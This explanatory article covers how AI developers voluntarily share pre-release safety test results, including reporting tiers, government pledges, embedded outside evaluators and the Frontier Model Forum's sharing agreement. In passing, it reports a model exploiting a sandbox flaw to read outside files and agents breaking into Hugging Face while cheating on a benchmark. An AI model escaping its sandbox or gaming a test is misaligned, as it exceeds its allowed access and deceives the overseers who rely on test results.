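# Voluntary sharing of AI safety test results before release, and its legal limits

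## What pre-release safety testing information is, and what makes it sensitive

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before releasing them. Voluntary sharing means telling competitors, governments or the public what the tests found without a legal duty to do so. The practice grew from 2023 around frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sharing results early can let others prepare for a danger, or fix the same fault in their own systems, before a model is widely used. Sharing is limited partly because some of the information would help an attacker, and partly because the law restricts it.

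Pre-release safety testing information covers which safety tests a developer ran on a model before release, how it ran them, what the results were and what it changed in response. Some of this information is non-sensitive, meaning that disclosing it would not materially help misuse, expose a system to attack, reveal trade secrets or break a legal duty of secrecy. Telling which information is sensitive takes some knowledge of the tests.

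### What developers test, and when

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring resist deliberate attempts to bypass them; an input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Developers also look for unwanted behaviour that a model may show without being asked, such as deceiving users or working around restrictions.

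Three safety testing methods recur in the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The FMF is an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring, so that testers can compare models over time. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In a controlled trial, one group of people follows a laboratory protocol with help from the model, and another with web search only. The difference in how many steps each group completes estimates what the model adds.

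The order in which developers run tests affects what can leak early. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually measure maximum capability after the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and before they add safeguards, because the model is then at its strongest. They test the safeguards afterwards, and again whenever they change the training data, the protections or the tools the model can use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model on its tests and safeguards, illustrates this sequence. Anthropic ran its automated biological tests on several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, then reported the highest score. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of protection, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also describes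 external evaluators whose findings informed the launch decision. One of them saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it.

By launch day a developer therefore holds test plans, question sets, scores for every snapshot, transcripts of the model's answers, experts' notes, logs of odd behaviour and a written risk judgement. Some of these records are easy to misread without context. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had models plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind one target but not a near-identical one. The older Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5, tried twice, delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other. A competitor or minister who heard only the numbers could easily judge the finished product by these two attempts from an unfinished model.

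### Who could use the results early

After launch, anyone with an account can test the released model and learn much of what the developer knows about how it behaves. Results from the version without safeguards stay rare because customers never get that version. The exception is when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because others can then often remove the safeguards themselves.

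A competing developer that heard of a result before launch could run the same test on its own unreleased model and fix a shared weakness before either product reached users. It could also use the news commercially. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) notes companies' worry that rivals who learned of a planned release date would change their own plans to launch first. Governments can do more with advance notice than anyone else, because they can book their own testers, prepare cyber-defence and police responses, and ask for further tests or stronger safeguards while the developer can still make changes without a recall. Among the public, Belfield points to schools, universities and job centres, which need time to adapt. Independent researchers could also dispute a test method before it is used in a launch decision. But published results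 also reach attackers and competitors, and nobody can make them secret again.

### Five grounds of sensitivity

Test information can be sensitive on five grounds, which differ in how long they last and in who can lift them.

One reason test information is sensitive is that it may be an information hazard, meaning true information that could enable harm if it spread, such as a correct answer about growing a dangerous virus. No one's consent removes this hazard, and it can last as long as the science behind it. A second reason is system security. Details that would help someone defeat a model's safeguards or steal its weights are sensitive, but usually only until the developer fixes the weakness.

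A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes steps to protect. Typical examples are training methods, datasets and computing budgets, which the owner is free to disclose. A company can also call information a trade secret for other reasons. Belfield mentions the allegation that openness about training data would expose copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits.

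The fourth ground is personal data about people in the test records, such as red-teamers, trial participants, and users whose conversations turned up in monitoring. Removing names may not be enough to hide someone's identity when only a few specialists in the world have the experience described. The last ground is government secrecy. If a state has classified a threat assessment, or lent its weapons specialists to write test questions, only the state can release the material. Weapons treaties bind the states that join them, and affect companies mainly through the national laws those states pass to carry them out, such as criminal prohibitions and export controls.

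Developers redact their reports on some of these grounds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes periodic risk reports with redactions to protect its training methods and the organisations it works with. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) left out proprietary information, material that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses still under revision. Unfinished analysis fits none of the five grounds. It is a reason to delay sharing, and a weaker reason than those grounds because early results are preliminary almost by definition.

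An outsider can check a developer's redactions if the developer shares the redacted text. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that included five passages withheld from the public. Those passages were thus too sensitive to publish but acceptable to share with METR.

### How detail and recipient change the answer

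The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* is the most explicit attempt to sort test information by recipient, which it does in three tiers. It is dated 18 March 2025, ten days before the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members. The public may learn the research question, the field of biology, the outline of the method, the participants' level of expertise, the main findings, the limits of the study, and the full results on public benchmarks.

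A second tier of information goes to trusted networks of government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key suppliers. They may receive detailed methods, full threat models (accounts of how a particular kind of attacker could cause harm) and the techniques testers used to draw out a model's full ability. Many of the experts consulted wanted those techniques made public, but the Frontier Model Forum found too little agreement to put them in the public tier. The private tier holds exploitable weaknesses of a specific model, the training data that improved its biology capabilities, and private question sets. These stay with those who must act on them, such as the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, a national security body. Details of a weakness may be shared more widely once someone has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

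The scheme marks eight of its eighteen categories to show that the tier may depend on the test result. For instance, the name of the tested model is normally public, but not if the test exposed a vulnerability that could significantly raise biological risk. Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that a developer claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should disclose more than usual, so that others can check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level. Withholding detail is a sensible protection against misuse, but it leaves outsiders with the least information when they have the most reason to want it, and an unusually thin report may itself reveal the result.

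Companies leave some test details unpublished for reasons other than hazard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the chemical and biological sections of the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. When one company published a kind of methodological detail that another omitted, the omission probably had more to do with habit or commercial caution than with danger.

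Belfield applies similar reasoning to an earlier moment, before training begins, when a developer has forecasts and plans but no results. Companies could then share eight kinds of information:

- the expected start and end dates of training;
- the expected amount of computation;
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences;
- the expected capability level, and whether it approaches a risk threshold;
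- plans for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, ownership, energy source and size of the computing clusters;
- physical, personnel and cyber security measures;
- the internal and external teams that will test the model, with their resources and time.

Of these items, only the names of the testers look easy to publish, since companies already give them in system cards. For most of the others, Belfield describes how disclosure could hurt the company commercially and benefit the public, but doesn't judge which matters more. Some information could be shared in different levels of detail with different audiences. On security, for example, a company could tell the public that its protection meets its own commitments, and tell its home government which level it has reached on a five-step scale from the research institute RAND and what measures it used to get there.

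Facts that reveal little on their own can reveal a lot when combined. Belfield wants outsiders to check the company's honesty by comparing dates, computation and data with the predicted capability. A rival could make the same comparison to estimate the strength and cost of a model it has never seen.

Belfield thinks that sharing test results with the public or a government should raise no concern under competition law, but that sharing them privately with a select group of competitors might. Results that pose an information hazard, however, should go to only a few recipients, so a disclosure that is safe on one ground may be risky on another.

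### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, a private 200-question test on troubleshooting biology experiments. The model scores 62%, while experts average 40%. The developer had decided beforehand that matching the expert average would count as crossing a threshold.

| Layer | Who could safely receive it before launch |
|---|---|
| That the developer ran the test | Everyone |
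| Whether the model crossed the threshold | Governments at once; everyone, as an overall risk level, once safeguards are ready |
| The score and the expert average | Governments at once; competitors and the public by launch |
| The method | Everyone in outline; governments, evaluators and trusted developers in detail |
| The questions | Everyone for one redacted sample; evaluators and government specialists for the full set |
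| The model's answers | The developer's own evaluators, and government specialists who need them |

Disclosing that a test took place doesn't help attackers. Its only drawback is that rivals learn a model has reached the testing stage, and developers sometimes choose to reveal more than that. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic's risk report described a model more capable than Mythos 5. News that a model has crossed a threshold is more sensitive, because it gives a government reason to act but also points attackers to a promising tool. The public announcement can therefore wait until the protections work.

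The score shows how far the model is from the threshold, which a yes or no does not. If the 200 questions are a fair sample of the field, chance alone gives a result of 62% a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way. The model is therefore clearly above the 40% threshold, but the test could not have settled whether it was above 60%. Developers ordinarily publish such figures. Anthropic, for example, reported that Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221. Before launch, the figure is sensitive mostly for commercial reasons, because it gives some indication of how strong the coming product is.

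Readers need the outline of the method to judge a score, including how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. The exact fine-tuning that raised the score could help someone who wanted to misuse the same ability, so it is shared only with trusted parties. The full question set may contain hazardous details. Once the questions circulate, they can also end up in training data, and later models may score well because they have seen them. Anthropic says it is confident in two biological design tests partly because their material is unpublished.

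The model's 124 correct answers are the most dangerous part of the test information, because together they amount to a better troubleshooting guide than the average expert could write. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers have no separate entry for a model's answers, but its reasons for keeping hazardous outputs private apply directly to them. A competitor gains little from the answers anyway, because it needs the test, or one like it, to find out whether its own model has the same ability.

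### An early design for sharing

A year before the Forum's tiers, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out a scheme for the whole exchange. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were based, so the design partly reflects a developer's view of what developers might accept.

Every frontier developer could contribute, whether it sells access to its models or publishes their weights. Governments would receive everything, including training methods and plans for upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks, harms and protective measures, including test results, but not on how individual developers build their models. Kolt and colleagues concede that these two kinds of information overlap, because a technique for making a model behave safely is also part of how a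 company builds it. Developers would have to contribute information to receive it, which rewards joining and prevents free-riding.

Competitors and experts would receive damaging reports without the developer's name, but governments with adequate information security would see the name. According to the proposal, this protection is imperfect because the tests themselves may identify the company. That seems likely to happen often, since there are so few frontier developers. To strengthen commitment, companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith.

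Anonymity addresses a concern outside the five grounds, that test results could damage a developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues list both risks among the reasons developers hold back, and suggest that legislators offer safe harbours, which protect developers from specified liability if they meet certain conditions. They also warn that a legal duty to disclose results might lead some companies to test less rigorously. Embarrassment alone does not make a result sensitive in the sense used here, but it gives a company a motive to call the result sensitive. Laws in the European Union and some US states now set their own rules on what a developer may redact.

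The proposal's cybersecurity list would send vulnerabilities disclosed through bug-bounty programmes to competing developers and outside experts. The Frontier Model Forum's later tiers, written about biology, are stricter on this point and would share an exploitable weakness only with those who must deal with it until someone has fixed it. Early warning helps a competitor whose model shares the flaw, but each additional recipient could leak it. Kolt and colleagues also left open whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a certain capability, and whether governments should hear before everyone else.

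## Public pledges and published test reports, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, companies gave the White House the first large set of promises to test AI models and share the findings. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Breaking a promise carried no penalty, so the public's gain depended on how precisely the promises were worded and whether outsiders could check that the companies had kept them.

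### The White House commitments of 2023

The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight commitments, two of which directly concern test results. In one, companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". The only definite step they commit to is establishing or joining a forum for developing shared standards and best practices. Such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and emerging risks, but a company could meet the commitment by joining one without ever sharing a test result.

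The promise to inform the public is firmer. Companies commit to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should cover safety evaluations, serious limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and results of the adversarial testing that the company used to judge whether the model was fit for release. It should include results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and the company decides what is responsible. The clause has no deadline, so a developer that published its report three weeks after launch could still claim to have kept the commitment.

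The scope of the commitments changed between the July and September signings. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the July wording, which covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The September wording covers models more powerful overall than the signatory's own most advanced model. A company that trailed the leaders could have released one model after another without any being covered by the July wording, but under the September wording each new best model of its own counts. Both versions leave out a model that is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task, and neither specifies who makes the comparison. The September limit applies only where a commitment mentions particular models. The information-sharing promise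 mentions none, so it arguably extends to every model a company has.

The document opens by describing the commitments as consistent with existing laws and regulations. Both red-teaming and sharing through a forum must be "consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Contracts are the loosest of these limits, because companies write their own. A company could keep a result private under a confidentiality agreement with a customer, supplier or outside tester without breaching the pledge. The commitments don't name competition law or offer protection to companies that share, and a promise to the White House could not have changed a statute.

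Companies intend the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". It is unclear whether a state or foreign law would count, or who would decide whether the issues are substantially the same. The European Union and some US states now regulate what frontier developers must publish, so a company could argue that its promise has lapsed, though the text equally supports the view that it still applies. Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the commitments were not undone.

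### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues tested how well the 16 signatories had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt, and scored every company on what it had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, scored lowest, at 13.3%.

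On information sharing the average was also 53%, but the four indicators behind that figure differ widely.

| Indicator | Companies credited, of 16 | Evidence that earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 | For the six largest scorers, membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
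| Belongs to a forum that passes on information about risks | 7 | Largely membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 | Agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to models |

Every company earned the first point by joining a consortium run by a US government standards agency, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members exchange sensitive information there. Without that indicator, the average drops from 53% to 37.5%. The points for the Frontier Model Forum are also generous, because its members did not announce their agreement to exchange such information until March 2025, three months after the cut-off date. Companies earned those points for belonging to a body whose members could share information, not for any known exchange of a test result.

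Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with government. Both companies had signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute that let it test their models directly. The institute, a Commerce Department body, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The information-sharing commitment was open to such loose interpretation that Meta claimed to have met it by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that material as public reporting, and gave credit for sharing only when it went beyond public information.

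Companies did better on public reporting, averaging 64%, though mainly on the parts that help sell a product. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI reported both.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the six highest places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten. Membership itself could earn two of the 30 points, but that accounts for less than seven of the nearly 34 percentage points between the groups. Early signatories also outscored later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the score reflects what companies would have done without any pledge.

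A zero in this study means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish proof. A developer that had briefed officials in confidence, and might not be allowed to reveal what it had shared, would score the same as one that had told them nothing, so the low score for government sharing could partly reflect secrecy. *MIT Technology Review* questioned the seven original signatories a year after they signed and also found less evidence of information sharing than of red-teaming and watermarking, though it relied on the companies' own brief answers. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of any future pledge publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it without the pledge.

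### Seoul and Hiroshima

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the one in Washington. Wang and colleagues list Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China among the signatories, as well as Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed in 2023. The companies again promised to work toward information sharing. They also agreed to be open with the public about how they manage severe risks, except where this would increase the risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. Under the commitments, companies should still share details too sensitive for the public with trusted recipients, such as their home governments, as appropriate.

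Under the Seoul text, different audiences could receive different amounts of detail, ten months before the Frontier Model Forum published its tiers for biology. The main product of the Seoul text was a set of company safety frameworks. These describe the dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, but not how any particular model performed.

The Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies asked companies to describe their practices in a common format. Its Hiroshima AI Process, begun under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 commitments. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a reporting framework for the code, in the form of a questionnaire that organisations developing advanced AI can choose to answer. Its seven parts cover:

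- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- transparency reports on advanced systems;
- governance and the handling of incidents;
- ways of marking AI-generated content;
- research on safety and societal risks;
- work that serves wider human interests.

Respondents explain, for instance, how they red-team their systems, whether they publish reports on capabilities and limitations, and how they share what they learn about risks.

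In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of answers from 20 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. The OECD found that many respondents were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help examine how a model behaves. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for risks to society as a whole. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside some large firms.

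These answers make companies easier to compare, but they don't show whether a company tested a particular model before releasing it. Organisations write the answers themselves, and the OECD does not audit them. The questions cover general practices, so a company could say it red-teams its advanced systems whether it finished red-teaming the latest one before or after launch. Companies with weak practices also have little reason to take part.

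### Reports that came after the model

The lack of a deadline led to a public dispute in spring 2025. On 25 March, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and within days added it to the free version of its app, without having published a report on the model's safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch in early April that Google had already tested and red-teamed the model. She said the company considered the release experimental and would publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, when the model became generally available.

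Google published a first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one near the end of the month. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the first card had too little detail to show whether Google was keeping its public commitments. In an August 2025 letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other outside testers.

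The critics have a stronger case that the delay went against the purpose of the pledges than that it broke their wording. A model that anyone can use in a free app has been released to the public in the ordinary sense, and the White House text makes no exception for experimental releases. But the text doesn't require the report to appear on the day of release. The public lost most of the benefit of early notice because people had already been using the model for three weeks when the card appeared.

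OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would not publish a separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That explanation is consistent with the 2023 commitments, which call for a report only when a model is more powerful overall than its predecessors and leave that judgement to the company.

### The White House accord of September 2026

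President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the next White House pledge, the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies belong to the six-member Frontier Model Forum and had signed the 2023 commitments.

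The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agree to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems".

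The accord also covers models in training, whereas the reporting duty in the 2023 text began only with a public release. Some of the incidents that preceded the accord involved systems under test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

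The accord provides for less sharing than its predecessor. Under its four layers, findings go up to the board, but not to a government, a competitor or the public. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the text doesn't require audit reports to be published, and sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no testing method. A company could carry out all four layers and tell outsiders only that it had passed. The agreement to develop standards together might lead companies to compare test methods, but it doesn't commit them to exchanging results.

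Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters the agreement was a start.

Better auditing rules would not remove the limits on what a test can establish. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford University, adds that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several interacting agents. An honest audit report could therefore be wrong about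 how a model will behave in use, which is a reason to publish the audit's methods as well as its conclusions.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific pledge, to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". If the companies kept these promises, a few outsiders would see nearly everything and the public would learn their conclusions.

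The right to publish soon became the main point of disagreement. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Safeguards under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring any evaluator from being embedded at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, but said that it routinely redacts confidential information.

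The commercial fear is understandable because, as Kolt and colleagues conceded, information about a model's risks overlaps with information about how a company builds it. Redacting the overlapping material protects the company's business but also weakens the published argument.

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms with METR, the evaluator that had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practice. METR may publicly dispute a redaction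 without revealing the withheld text.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company keeps some safety information out of its public reports because of misuse risks and commercial secrets. Independent evaluators are meant to read that material on the public's behalf and report evidence and conclusions drawn from it.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators on the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle level receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can contest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started on the lowest level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, which had already been published. Anthropic says it will consider wider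 rights for SecureBio after the review.

Accenture, a consulting firm and the first embedded evaluator Anthropic has named, may not be independent of the company. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess, and Accenture appears not to meet that standard. Non-profits that fund their own work avoid this conflict, but they still depend on the developer for access.

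Developers also control how freely their own staff talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. An evaluator who depends on interviews learns less if staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with employees.

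OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each assessor receives the resources its task requires, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, in which it will state what it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be redacted, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

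The terms are stricter for what Apollo learns in conversations with employees. Apollo may publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An employee could therefore warn Apollo about an undocumented problem, and the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

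In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi praises the choice of assessors and accepts that the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord. He argues that they do not provide the employee-level access Altman promised, but hopes the pilot will lead to it. Judging by the public terms, he seems right. OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic start with roughly the same access as an internal risk team, with named exceptions. Starting with that broader access lets an evaluator follow up a problem that nobody thought to include in the assignment.

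## The Frontier Model Forum agreement between competing developers

In 2023 companies promised the White House to work toward sharing safety information with one another, but the promise included no channel for doing so. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum created one in March 2025 by signing an agreement to exchange certain kinds of safety information in confidence.

### What the companies agreed

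The Frontier Model Forum had a mandate to build a channel for sharing information between its members from its launch in July 2023. It tried out briefings that told researchers at member companies about material other members had already published, such as several jailbreaks from Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum also spent a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the companies could exchange and which legal protections they needed. It announced the agreement on 28 March 2025.

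The Forum has not published the text of the agreement, so outsiders depend on the Forum's summaries. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director wrote for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, calls it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". The wording suggests that a company may decide case by case whether to share, and none of the summaries mentions a minimum contribution.

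Anything a member shares has to fall into one of three categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Could it come from tests before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | A jailbreak | Yes, from safeguard tests |
| Threats | Attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission | The methods of a group trying to break into a developer's systems | Rarely, since most come to light through monitoring |
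| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with developing a chemical weapon | Yes, from dangerous-capability evaluations |

Pre-release test results fit naturally under the agreement's "capabilities of concern" category. None of the summaries of the agreement limits its categories to released models or includes a deadline for sharing, so a company could apparently comply by sharing a result months before launch or a year after it.

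The Forum kept the agreement's subject matter narrow so that it would focus on risks distinctive to frontier AI, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber-attacks, and bring together the teams that work on them. A finding that a model gives biased answers would probably fall outside the agreement.

The fullest account of the terms is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief dated 12 May. Recipients may use shared information for nine purposes only:

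- detecting threats and gathering intelligence on attackers;
- developing models more safely, for instance by generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap;
- preparing for safety and security incidents;
- designing evaluations, including benchmarks and red-teaming exercises;
- strengthening safeguards against known methods of attack;
- safety research;
- writing internal policies and compliance procedures on AI safety and security;
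- monitoring for abnormal behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse;
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

The permitted uses do not include setting prices, choosing a launch date or winning customers from a rival. Some permitted uses still have commercial value, because a developer that trains its model to resist a jailbreak reported by a competitor ends up with a better product. A manager who hears about a dangerous capability in a competitor's unreleased model would also find it hard to ignore when planning a launch. The Forum hasn't explained whether recipients must keep shared information away from commercial staff, who checks how they use it, or what happens to a company that breaks the terms.

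The Frontier Model Forum describes the protections only briefly. In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, it wrote that its legal and technical systems allow secure, confidential exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with competition law. A contract that binds the six companies to secrecy can't exempt them from competition law or from a court order to hand over documents.

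### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the situation |
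| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities informed and able to oversee safety | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Actors | Industry, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

A single jailbreak could lead to information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The developer shares information if its testers find the jailbreak before launch and it tells the other Forum members. If someone later uses the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the law may require the developer to report the incident to an authority. The developer responds to the incident by blocking the user and repairing the safeguard.

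The distinction matters to the Forum because it thinks legal duties to report can discourage voluntary sharing. The Forum argues that if taking part in a sharing scheme exposes companies to reporting requirements, they "will rationally limit what they share". Fear of penalties, lawsuits or lost business has the same effect. Testers notice many odd results that later prove harmless. If mentioning one to a competitor could start a regulatory deadline or supply evidence for a fine, a company's lawyers will want to wait until the facts are clear, and an early warning loses much of its value by then. The Forum therefore wants legislators to define reportable incidents precisely and leave near misses and early signs of trouble mainly to voluntary channels. Its own channel plays no part in mandatory reporting, as the Forum explained in slides for a US government workshop two days after the brief.

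This argument is plausible, but the Forum's funders are the companies that would have to file the reports and pay the penalties. The brief gives no example of an AI developer that withheld a finding for this reason. A law could stop regulators from using what a company told the Forum as evidence, while still requiring the company to report any serious incident through the official route. Sharing would then create no extra legal risk.

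The Forum favours voluntary contact with governments. Its brief describes a developer telling an agency about a new capability or preliminary red-teaming results. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on when an agency might have to disclose such information to the public.

### Who pays and who benefits

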